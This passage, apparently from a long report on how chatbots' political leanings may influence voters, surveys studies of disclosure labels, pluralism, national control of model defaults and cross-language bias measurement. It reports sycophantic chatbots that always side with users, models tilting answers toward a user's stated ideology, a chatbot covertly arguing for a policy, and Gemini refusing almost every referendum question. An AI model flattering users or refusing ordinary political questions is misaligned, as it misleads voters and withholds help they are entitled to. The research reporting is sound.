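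A truthful notice would also have to tell everyone about the same bias, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people only about a bias towards the other side. If ChatGPT told all its users that it leaned left, conservatives would probably discount its answers, but progressives might not, and some might trust it more.

The content of a disclosure also matters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that was secretly arguing for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by practically the same amount, 13.1 points, with a prominent label saying the chatbot was an AI. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) also found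 that labels did not make written policy messages less persuasive.

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also read the chatbot's instructions and which position it would argue for. Support in this group still rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as without the disclosure. This is good evidence for disclosing directed persuasion, but it is harder to apply to a model's default political leaning, because the provider has no instruction to persuade that it could reveal.

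Trust can also fall while influence stays much the same. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Warnings that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made it seem slightly less trustworthy and objective. The warnings did not reliably make people less convinced they were right or more willing to make amends, though the study could not rule out a small effect. The results may differ from those for the partisan warnings because people have little reason to argue with a chatbot that agrees with them.

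### Choosing among viewpoints

Knowing that a chatbot leans politically is of limited use to voters who can't get other views from it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can represent people who disagree, two of which give users more to choose from.

Under *Overton pluralism*, an answer includes every reasonable position. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count a position as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Under *steerable pluralism*, the model answers faithfully from a perspective that the user specifies. A voter could ask for a Green view of the climate levy, or for the view of Bavarian farmers. Under *distributional pluralism*, the model gives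 each answer as often as a chosen population would. This is the opinion-matching version of neutrality, and it offers an individual voter no choice because she sees only one answer drawn from the mix.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much of the range current models covered. They asked 1,209 Americans to write their own views on subjective questions, vote on one another's statements, and rate how well eight models' answers represented them. The votes sorted people into groups with similar views. The measure is simple:

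coverage = viewpoints represented / all viewpoints found

A viewpoint counts as represented if its holders rate the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control, so an answer that represented two of them would score 0.33. If 61% of people held one of those two views and 5% held the other, the same answer would score 0.66 when viewpoints are weighted by popularity.

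Across 60 questions, the models' average coverage of viewpoints ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised coverage to only 0.69. A voter who consulted all eight would still have missed almost a third of the viewpoints, which weakens the argument that people can avoid one chatbot's leaning by using another. Newer models may do better, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even fairly small models can learn to present several viewpoints in one answer.

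Covering more viewpoints doesn't necessarily make an answer more neutral. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), models with higher coverage tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality. Someone still has to decide which positions are reasonable.

Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model to speak for a broad group may produce a stereotype. Averages can hide such errors. In an invented example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a policy is supported by 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size. A model that swaps the two figures misrepresents both groups badly but still gets the overall support of 50% right. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 studies and found none meeting their criteria that tested Overton pluralism separately by country or social group. There is therefore little evidence on whether an answer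 that satisfies Americans would also cover the views of Brazilians.

### When choice becomes flattery

Hall suggests that companies could offer models with different political views, so that nobody feels a company is dictating values to everyone. He also sees a danger that people will pick the model that agrees with them and hear only what they already believe.

Models adapt to their users' politics even when users aren't offered a choice of political settings. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), models shifted their answers towards a user's position when she stated her ideology. Asking the same question in the other side's vocabulary reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models also covered fewer viewpoints when they had information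 about the user's beliefs.

In reply, supporters of user choice can point out that voters don't seem to want much flattery. In Hall's data, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that raters saw as unslanted. Stray and colleagues tested this more directly by writing some answers from one side's perspective and others with a paragraph for each side. Conservatives' approval averaged 0.74 for answers from their own side and 0.68 for balanced ones, and liberals' averaged 0.75 and 0.69. Balance reduced approval much more on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26% and some people objected to any mention of the other side. A company competing for users would therefore lose little by offering balance on most issues, but would be tempted to drop it on the most divisive ones. Ratings of single answers also don't measure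 which chatbot people would return to after a year.

Flattery is less worrying for election results than for public debate. A chatbot that told everyone they were right would harden opinions on both sides, but it would not push a whole electorate in one direction, as a shared leaning can. This holds only if the chatbot flatters all sides equally, and some models don't. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that, in controlled debates, models adopted left-wing users' positions 48% of the time in the first turn and 82% by the fifth, compared with 9% and 19% for users on the radical right. Some of that gap may reflect reasonable caution about endorsing extreme views. Still, a menu of viewpoints would be unfair if the model represented some of them poorly, so a provider would need to test each option before offering it.

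A voter who chooses a chatbot's viewpoint at least knows about it. If she selects a conservative perspective, she can switch it off or ask for the opposing one, whereas she may never learn that the chatbot has guessed her politics from her vocabulary. But the provider still decides which viewpoints to offer, and its own political default still reaches everyone who never opens the settings.

### The standard set by voting advice applications

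Voting advice applications already disclose much more than chatbots do. The Wahl-O-Mat publishes the statements it puts to voters, and the parties supply their own answers. Because the positions and the matching method are public, a voter can check her result, a party can object if its position is misrepresented, and a regulator can test the application with thousands of invented voters to see whether some party wins too often. In *AP warns* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says that two Dutch applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, interpret party positions in a transparent and verifiable way, but it warns voters against asking chatbots for voting advice because nobody can verify how they arrive at it.

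Openness does not make these websites neutral, but it lets anyone see their editors' choices and argue about them before the election. The editors choose the statements, and a questionnaire with many questions about farming will separate the parties differently from one about housing. The formula also affects the results. In the earlier example, a voter and a party differed by 25 points on one question and 100 on the other, which gave an agreement of about 47 out of 100. Using the plain average of the differences, 62.5, instead of squaring them would give an agreement of only 37.5.

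A chatbot could meet much of the same standard when a voter asks which party fits her views. It could ask her to respond to the published statements, then use a public formula to compare her answers with the positions the parties have approved. It can't do this when she asks whether the climate levy is a good idea, because there is no approved list of answers to calculate from. The provider could still have testers ask that question a thousand times and publish the replies.

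## The case for letting each country set its own political defaults

Publishing a chatbot's replies would let Brazilians see how it treats their parties, but not change it. Supporters of local control think Brazilians should be able to do both. They argue that if a foreign provider's influence is wrong because people outside the electorate hold the power, the remedy is to give that power to the electorate. Brazilians should therefore control the defaults they encounter before their own elections, even if a company in San Francisco still builds the model.

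The same principle also helps American voters. Under the self-determination argument, they had no complaint against an American company. But if every electorate should control its own defaults, Americans have as good a claim as anyone.

The appeal of letting each country set its own political defaults depends on what it gets to set. A country could decide which laws the chatbot must obey, which local facts and parties it covers, what range of views it treats as reasonable, or what stance it takes.

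### What self-determination requires

France bans the publication of new opinion polls on the day before an election and on election day. A provider that let its chatbot announce one anyway would be overruling the French on how to run their own election, so self-determination requires the provider to comply. The law has this authority because the French elect the parliament that made it and courts can review it. The argument does not support a censorship law that the people subject to it had no part in making.

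The case is clearest for local facts and party coverage. Voters can't choose a party they have never heard of, and a German who doesn't know that parties usually need 5% of the vote to enter parliament may misjudge what a vote for a small party will do. The best model overall may not be the best for a particular electorate. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tested models' knowledge across languages and found that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked first overall but did not rank first in 36 of the 91 languages. The models' ranking was still broadly similar across languages.

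Deciding which views a chatbot should treat as reasonable is harder, because the range differs between countries. All the large British parties support a tax-funded National Health Service, whereas Americans still argue about whether the government should insure everyone. A chatbot that applied the American range in Britain would present tax-funded health care as evenly contested, though few British voters dispute it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the company's models to give each position attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but does not specify whose acceptance counts. The principle of self-determination suggests using acceptance in the country that is voting.

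Following local opinion too closely would trap a country in its current views. In 1959 Swiss men, the only eligible voters, rejected votes for women by about two to one, and in 1971 they accepted them by almost the same margin. A chatbot that divided the space in its answers by voters' opinions in 1959 would have given women's suffrage about a third of it. Local opinion therefore works better as a minimum. The chatbot should include every view with real support in the country and be free to add others, because people can't reconsider a policy if they never hear the alternatives.

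Self-determination does not require a chatbot to take a local political stance. If 60% of a country favours the climate levy, that majority can already get its way by voting, and the minority is entitled to make up its own mind. Parliament might still have a chatbot recommend the levy, much as governments pay for information campaigns, but this would slightly enlarge the majority that the recommendation was based on. Suppose a fifth of voters consult the chatbot, and before each election it wins over 2% of the levy's opponents among them, while nobody moves the other way. Support would rise from 60% to 60.16% after one election and to about 61.6% after ten.

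### What OpenAI lets countries change

OpenAI promises in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that localising ChatGPT (adapting it to a particular country) may affect its language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, it has to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. It also has to identify anything OpenAI has added.

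The policy clearly allows for local law and rules out taking a different stance in each country, but it is less clear about whether the range of views presented can vary. An answer about public health insurance that reflects opinion in Washington does not reflect opinion in London, so OpenAI can't both keep the balance identical everywhere and weight each position by how widely it is accepted locally.

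It is also unclear whether a local version could refuse to discuss more subjects than the global one. Under the *Model Spec*, localisation may override only the lowest level of rules, called guidelines, unless the law requires more. Objectivity is above that level, but the rule that no topic is off limits is a guideline, so a local version could override it. However, a separate rule lists refusals to discuss polarising topics among the ways a model might wrongly steer its users, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that such a refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

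The promise about balance also covers only what OpenAI offers directly to consumers. On the day OpenAI published the promise, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working with an Emirati firm on a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates. One person who had worked on the project said the country hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI could make this version by further training an existing model, without building a new one. The public in the Emirates would still get the global ChatGPT, with notices where local law restricts an answer.

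OpenAI's other partnerships have had little to do with political answers. OpenAI aimed for ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase of its OpenAI for Countries programme. A pilot in Estonia adapts ChatGPT to the school curriculum. In November 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement with Chile's government on the use of AI in public administration, training for civil servants and help for start-ups. These projects show that governments want AI adapted to their countries, but they don't give Estonian or Chilean voters any say in how ChatGPT describes their parties.

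### Publicly funded national models

A country can also build its own model. Switzerland has Apertus, developed mainly by two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL. Its developers have published the model, its code and its training data, so a Swiss party that suspects a slant can inspect far more than any commercial provider would show it.

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe how they tried to give the model of that name Swiss values. They wrote a charter of 11 articles based on the country's constitutional traditions, such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. They separated controversial requests from ordinary ones and collected many possible answers to each, some from models playing assorted characters. A judge model read the charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. Training then made Apertus more likely to write answers like those that scored well.

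The researchers also surveyed 163 Swiss residents. Excluding those who were unsure, an average of 97.3% agreed that chatbots should usually or always follow each article. That is less impressive than it sounds, since few people would object to an article about preventing harm. The article on collective decisions is more political. Under it, the model should present information neutrally, but also prefer local and decentralised solutions and "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". This is a fair description of how Switzerland governs itself, but it is also a political stance that a Swiss campaigner who wants to abolish the army would have good reason to object to.

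Nobody has yet shown that the charter changed how Apertus answers voters' questions about politics. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the judge by having a model make good answers progressively worse and checking whether the judge ranked them correctly, which is weak evidence of how the finished chatbot behaves. None of the 66 models Barmettler tested was Swiss, and their countries of origin did not predict their political positions, so a Swiss model would not necessarily be closer to Swiss voters.

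Few voters may ever ask Apertus a question. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people have downloaded the model more than four million times and that the canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate official documents. But a member of the Apertus team said it was a foundation for others to adapt, never meant to rival ChatGPT. An engineer at a Swiss company that uses it estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

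The Netherlands has a similar project, GPT-NL. On its *GPT-NL* page, the Dutch research organisation TNO asks of existing chatbots, "Who decides how these models work?" TNO is building an alternative with the country's forensic institute and SURF, an IT cooperative of Dutch universities. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* puts the public budget at €13.5 million and reports that five organisations began trying out a test version in February 2026. However, IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* describes the model as a tool for sectors such as government and health care, not a chatbot for casual conversation, so it can't do much about the answers Dutch voters get from ChatGPT.

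A home-grown model may not know its own country better than a foreign one does. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, tested ten models on questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams in six countries. On the Korean questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88% and the Korean company Naver's HyperClovaX 72%. On the Thai questions, GPT-4o scored 73% and a Thai model 46%. Alibaba's larger Qwen2 model beat GPT-4o on the Chinese questions, by 85% to 82%. The Thai model was much smaller than the leading ones, so these results partly reflect money and size, but most countries would face the same limits.

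National models are also less independent of one another than their names suggest. The Thai model in that study was adapted from Meta's Llama 3, as was a Swedish one. Singapore has based a version of its national model on Apertus. Qwen3, made by Alibaba in China, was the judge that scored answers against the Swiss charter. As with rival chatbots that share training data, common components could give different countries' models the same leaning.

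### Letting the public write the rules

Voters could instead influence the rules of the chatbots they already use. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and the model trained on them showed less bias in a test of social stereotypes. On questions from American opinion surveys, though, the two models had similar political leanings. This was a single experiment with small models in one country, but it suggests that people can rewrite a chatbot's principles without changing its politics much.

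OpenAI has also asked for public input. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that about 1,000 people reviewed the behaviour of OpenAI's models and proposed rules in pilot studies. They were not a representative sample, though their views led to some changes. This input shapes one set of rules for the whole world, so Germans get a small say in those rules but no particular control over how the models handle German elections.

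National panels could fix that, but they would have to decide how to handle disagreement within their own countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared people's preferences with models' answers in several countries. Preferences varied widely within every country, while the models' answers mostly expressed secular and self-expression values. The pattern of preferences was similar across countries, possibly because the questions were about everyday matters rather than politics. Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite other research in which preferences differed substantially between countries. Even so, a single German or Brazilian stance would misrepresent many Germans and Brazilians. A panel is better suited to questions of procedure, such as whether a chatbot should mention German parties polling below 5%.

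### When the government takes control

The most serious danger is that "local control" will mean control by whoever is in office. China has gone furthest. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and have forbidden content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

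A 2024 technical standard set numerical thresholds for these principles. Providers had to keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A provider therefore could not meet the standard by having its chatbot refuse everything political, because the chatbot also had to answer some political questions acceptably.

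This kind of control can be hard to detect from a model's general leaning. In Barmettler's tests, Chinese and Western models took similar positions on Swiss policy questions, although Barmettler also cites research in which Chinese models favoured centralised government. A government that wants to protect itself has little reason to care about a chatbot's answers on a Swiss minimum wage, but it does care about answers on its own record, so a test would have to ask about that record to find the interference.

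Defenders reply that China is not an example of self-determination, because its citizens can't vote the government out and the defenders' principle gives control to electorates, not rulers. That is a fair answer in theory, but a provider that agrees to follow local law in France will get the same request from governments that no free electorate chose. It would then have to decide which governments speak for their people, a remarkable power for a foreign company. Elected governments also have a stake in the next election.

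Defenders therefore want independent electoral bodies, not ministries, to set the local rules. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat is a better precedent than the Dutch model, whose next phase is led by the interior ministry, according to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026). The agency that publishes Wahl-O-Mat also belongs to an interior ministry, but a board of members of parliament oversees the agency's political balance. Outsiders can also challenge the site in court. In 2019 a small party, Volt, complained that users could compare only eight parties at a time, which put little-known parties at a disadvantage. A court in Cologne ordered the agency to stop offering the site in that form, and the agency later let users compare all the parties.

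A local body can lose its independence, however. India's Supreme Court ruled in March 2023 that the chief justice should sit on the panel that selects election commissioners until parliament passed a law on appointments. That December, parliament passed one that gave the seat to a government minister, so the government now has two of the three votes. It would be safer to also limit local bodies to correcting facts and adding missing parties. An incumbent would gain much less by capturing a body that can't remove views or choose a stance.

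### Borders, languages and voters abroad

Critics also object that facts should not change at a border. Google Maps already shows Kashmir's boundaries differently to users in India, where the law requires maps to include the disputed territory. Chatbots' political answers could also come to differ by country. *Same question, different history* (2026), an audit of 11 models in 12 languages, treats chatbots as "a new everyday medium of national memory". It covers 21 disputes in which different nations claim credit for the same achievement. For instance, Russians credit Alexander Popov with inventing radio, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi.

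Defenders can accept the objection and keep most of their view. German and Brazilian voters need different facts, but those facts can be true everywhere. When two countries disagree, the chatbot can describe the disagreement to users in both. A sensible test is whether the provider could show Pakistanis an answer written for Indians without having to correct it.

Language is a poor guide to where a person votes. Germany and Switzerland each have a party called the FDP, so "What does the FDP want?" has two correct answers in German. The chatbot can ask which country the person votes in, but knowing the country may change the values reflected in its answer as well as the facts. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that naming a country made three models' answers noticeably more collectivist than answers to Americans with no country named, and that naming the country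 generally mattered more than the language of the question. A Swiss voter who mentions her country to get an answer about the right FDP might also get advice shaped by a model's assumptions about what Swiss people value.

Many citizens vote from abroad, so a chatbot can't rely on location alone to choose its defaults either. About 1.5 million people in Germany can vote in Turkish elections. If the chatbot used only location, a Turkish citizen in Berlin who asked about a Turkish election would get the defaults for a German one. It should therefore base its facts and party coverage on the election she asks about, and give her a full list of Turkish parties. Its legal restrictions should still come from German law, because applying Turkish speech law to her would extend the Turkish government's control to people living in Germany.

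## Whether models share one leaning across countries and languages

Separate rules for each country matter most if the same model would otherwise push Germans, Brazilians and Americans in one political direction. The worry about correlated influence also depends on whether the model leans the same way in each country. Researchers have reported for years that chatbots lean left, mostly based on questionnaires. The pattern is less regular when models vote on real proposals, work in smaller languages or learn something about the person asking.

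### Ways of measuring a leaning

Researchers usually measure a model's political leaning by asking it to agree or disagree with a list of statements, then comparing its answers with those of parties or plotting them on a chart. The best-known chart comes from the Political Compass, a website from 2001 that turns answers to 62 statements into a position on an economic axis and a social one.

Questionnaires are quick and easy to repeat, but they assign a position to any model that answers, even one that is guessing. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out the compass's unpublished scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers. In their tests, which rotated the answer options, a model that guessed or always picked the first option would on average score exactly in the centre. A small model that scores near the centre may therefore be moderate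 or may not have understood the questions. The centre of the chart also needn't match the centre of any country's politics.

Researchers can instead have a model vote on real proposals, such as parliamentary motions or referendums, and compare its votes with those of political parties. Real proposals include details and costs that general statements leave out. But a yes or no doesn't show how firmly the model holds its position, and a model that tends to say yes will appear to side with the parties that vote yes most often.

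Open answers, which the model writes freely, come closest to what users read. People or another model then judge which side each answer favours, and they can make mistakes. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had models reply to politicians' social media posts and used another model to label each reply as supportive, opposed, neutral or uncertain. People checked the labels on 35 replies and found four wrong.

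The format alone can change the result. When Debevc and colleagues let models write out their reasoning before choosing an option, the models' positions on the compass moved. Röttger and colleagues had found in 2024 that answers also shifted with the prompt's wording. Comparisons between models may be more reliable. Barmettler cites research by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model accounted for more than 90% of the variation in results and the phrasing for less than 2%.

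### Swiss questions and Swiss referendums

Barmettler's own study is especially useful because it applied two methods to the same models. In the first, Barmettler asked 66 models 67 questions from the Smartvote questionnaire in German, leaving out its eight questions on dividing up a budget. Each question came with arguments for and against the proposal. The study compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, who had answered the same questions before the 2023 election.

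All 66 models fell within a small area to the left of the parliament's centre. On a map that captures about two thirds of the politicians' differences, the models were nearest to two moderate parties, the Green Liberals and the Centre. Across all the questions, they generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Open models did not differ from closed ones, and newer versions had not moved consistently in either direction.

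The models also agreed with each other more than politicians of the same party did. Among 19 leading models from different families, built by competing companies in several countries, the average agreement between any two was 92.3 out of 100, compared with 88.6 between two politicians of the same party. Two people who answered at random would score about 69 on this scale, so both figures are less impressive than they look. On the questionnaire, where "yes" and "rather yes" are 25 points apart, the typical gap was about 28 points between two models and 34 between two party colleagues.

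Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked for a yes or no on each. Gemini refused almost every time, which left eight models. Swiss parties publish recommendations before each referendum, so Barmettler measured agreement as the share of referendums on which a model's answer matched a party's recommendation.

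The leftward pattern disappeared in the referendums. Compared with the questionnaire, agreement fell by 37 points for the Social Democrats and 33 for the Greens, but by only 6 for the FDP, a centre-right party. Five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre. The models had favoured the Social Democrats over the Centre by 4 points on the questionnaire, but favoured the Centre by 22 points in the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict which side it took in the referendums. The questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums only two, which explains some of the general fall in agreement, but not why agreement fell so much more for the left than for the centre-right.

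Barmettler suggests that models support progressive principles but are cautious about specific laws. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than others, so a model that rejects most proposals will agree with them less without becoming conservative. This description fits Grok and Mistral well. Grok voted yes in only 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral in 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. But none of the other six models clearly departed from an even split between yes and no, so caution can't be the whole explanation.

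Some models may have remembered the results. GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote in 47 of the 48 referendums. Barmettler argues that remembering who won would not determine which party a model agrees with. This is not very convincing, because the Centre party is often on the winning side in Swiss referendums, so a model that repeated the results would tend to agree with that party. A better argument is that models did not do significantly worse on referendums held after their release, though for some models this check covers only eight referendums.

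The referendum result comes from one author's study of eight usable models. All eight moved away from the left, which would happen by chance about one time in 256 if each were equally likely to move either way. Why they moved is less clear. Barmettler calls the questionnaire abstract and the referendums concrete, but the questionnaire's question about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month is already fairly concrete.

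### Motions in three parliaments

Other evidence suggests that models can still lean left when they vote on real proposals. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, along with the parties' votes. They removed the introductions, which often contain persuasive language, and kept only the action each motion proposed. They then told the models to vote for or against each motion, with the option to abstain on the Spanish ones. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and six small open models, plus a Norwegian model and a Spanish model that each voted on their own country's motions.

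In all three countries the models agreed most with parties on the left and least with those on the right. In the Netherlands they agreed most with parties such as the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals and the alliance of Greens and Labour, and least with Geert Wilders's PVV and the far-right Forum for Democracy. In Norway they agreed most with the Red Party, the Socialist Left and the Greens, and least with the Conservatives and the Progress Party. In Spain they rarely agreed with the conservative People's Party or the far-right Vox. The Norwegian and Spanish models followed the same pattern as the foreign ones.

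Chen and colleagues also placed the models on a map that political scientists use for European parties, based on expert ratings from 0 to 10. They worked out a formula that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. The Dutch result was more moderate than the agreement figures suggest. The models scored roughly 4 to 6 on economics and 5 to 6 on cultural questions, where 10 is the most traditional and the main progressive parties score 1 or 2. This may be partly due to noise, because several of the small models were unsure of their votes, and near-random votes would tend to put a model near the middle.

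A model's tendency to approve proposals could also affect the agreement figures. Most motions call for government action, so a model that approves most of them will match the parties that do the same. If left-wing opposition parties support more motions than governing parties, such a model will look left-wing.

A further test avoids this problem by changing only the name of the party behind a motion. The measure is

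index = 100 × (share supported with the party's name − share supported without it)

If a model supports 60% of motions when the prompt names no party, and 54% of the same motions when the prompt attributes them to Vox, its index for Vox is −6. In the actual results, the clearest and most consistent penalties fell on right-wing parties, including Vox, the PVV and the Progress Party. GPT-4o mini penalised the right in all three countries. Some of the small models were more erratic. DeepSeek's small model supported fewer motions when they were attributed to almost any Spanish party, and Llama 2 supported more when they were attributed to parties across the spectrum.

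A right-wing party can lose support on this test even if the model isn't biased against its policies. This matters because voters usually know which party a proposal comes from. But the penalty isn't universal. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, a model advising German voters recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two parties with roots on the left.

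The results from the Swiss referendums and the parliamentary motions support different conclusions. The models that voted on the motions were older and mostly much smaller, which may explain the difference. To find out, someone would need to give both sets of proposals to the same models.

### Distance from the Brazilian public

Freitas, Borges and Borges (2026), in *Modelos de linguagem e viés político*, compared models with the Brazilian public rather than with a party, using a national survey carried out just after the 2022 presidential election. They put 22 of its questions, 50 times each and in Portuguese, to GPT-4o, Grok 3 and models from Google and DeepSeek, then compared each model's average answer with the average Brazilian's.

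The models were generally more liberal than Brazilians on abortion, religious teaching in schools and the rights of gay couples, and less punitive on crime. They also defended democratic institutions more firmly. All four strongly rejected having a strong leader who ignores the rules, while Brazilians on average rejected it only slightly. The models were close to the public on economic questions, but less supportive of Bolsa Família and Auxílio Brasil, two programmes of cash payments to poor families. A conservative Brazilian could reasonably call these models left-wing on moral questions, while a supporter of cash payments could complain that they were not left-wing enough on welfare.

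Models from different companies differed less from one another than from the public. Their differences didn't always match the companies' reputations. For example, Grok supported a ban on firearms and DeepSeek opposed one. Freitas and colleagues think the models may reflect the views of educated elites, because journalists, academics and institutions write so much of the training text.

If half the public supports a policy and half opposes it, the average answer is "it depends", which few people may have given. Comparing averages then makes a model that supports the policy look far from the public, although half the country agrees with it. The economic comparison is also limited because it uses only five questions.

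A model with the same leaning everywhere can be more liberal than one country's public and more conservative than another's. Suppose a model's answer about abortion is 70 in every country, on a scale from 0 (ban it) to 100 (allow it freely), and public opinion averages 40, 60 and 80 in three invented countries. The model is 30 points more liberal than the first public, 10 points more liberal than the second and 10 points more conservative than the third. Its answers could therefore make the first two countries more liberal and the third more conservative. Influence from one source is correlated in content across countries, but it pushes them in the same direction only if their publics are on the same side of the model's position.

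### Models and their makers

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, found that a model's leaning depends on which company built it, which is evidence against competing models sharing one leaning. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using simple requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed each description to the model that wrote it and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. They never asked a model for its own opinion, so the test is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is.

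Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minorities comparatively highly, and Russian models did the same for people who supported Russia. Ratings differed most between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher, while the Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher.

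Models from American companies also differed from one another. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures linked to progressive causes, and Grok to figures linked to national sovereignty. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok than to Gemini.

These results conflict less with Barmettler's than they seem to. Buyl and colleagues were looking for differences, so they subtracted the average across languages or regions before comparing them. This would have removed any leftward leaning that all 19 models shared, so the models could share a leaning and still show these differences. The subjects tested also affect how much models differ, since Swiss wages are not a sensitive topic in China. Some of the differences may also come from the judging, because each model judged its own descriptions.

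In a newer comparison, Osman and colleagues collected 4,600 posts by politicians from governing and opposition groups in 23 countries, translated them into English where necessary, and asked models in seven different ways for a stance on each post. They reported results for the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Palestine. The models came from American and Chinese companies and from developers in Russia, Israel, Qatar and Europe.

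Most models favoured posts by Democrats, who were in opposition, and opposed posts by Republicans. Most also opposed the Russian ruling party more often than they supported it. GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest model in the study, consistently supported 4 of 100 posts from that party and opposed 17. It consistently supported 42 posts from the Russian opposition and opposed 2. This is some evidence that models from different makers agree, but only loosely, since Luna took neither side consistently on 79 of the Russian ruling party's posts. An Israeli model never opposed anyone, which looks more like a tendency to agree than a political position.

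### The same question in another language

A model could also lean differently in each language it uses. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested this in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, using 239 statements from European voting advice applications in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They excluded nine of their 15 models because the answers changed too much with the wording. The remaining six expressed much the same political views in all five languages. The main exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

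Weeber and colleagues then retrained two of the models on English party manifestos to make them lean further left or right. The models' opinions shifted almost equally in all five languages. This is stronger evidence of a shared leaning than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers changed the models' politics in one language and observed the effect in the others. A company that adjusts its model's politics in English may therefore unintentionally change what German and Italian voters read.

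Models' answers differ more outside the main Western languages. The descriptions that Buyl and colleagues collected were very similar in English, French and Spanish, but those in Russian were more critical of the West, and those in Chinese were harsher on people who opposed the Chinese government. Differences between languages don't necessarily reflect their speakers' outlook, though. Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass to eight models from Google and Alibaba in 14 languages, and concluded that the models' positions shifted with the language but didn't show a distinct cultural outlook in each.

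Switzerland is a good place to check this because people who speak different languages vote on the same proposals. Barmettler gave the models the 48 referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh, using the government's own translations. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the referendums, Claude on 94%, Llama on 58% and Mistral on 50%. Random yes-or-no answers would match across all four languages 12.5% of the time.

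Llama voted yes on 94% of the proposals in Italian and 54% in French. Mistral voted yes on 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, although it declined to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. These differences did not match how German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland actually vote, so the models weren't reproducing local opinion. An Italian speaker in Lugano could get different advice from a German speaker in Zurich for no political reason.

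Refusal rates also varied. Gemini refused 98% of the short German questions and 54% of those in Romansh. It refused only 13% when it received the whole voter booklet, so the length of the question mattered as much as the language.

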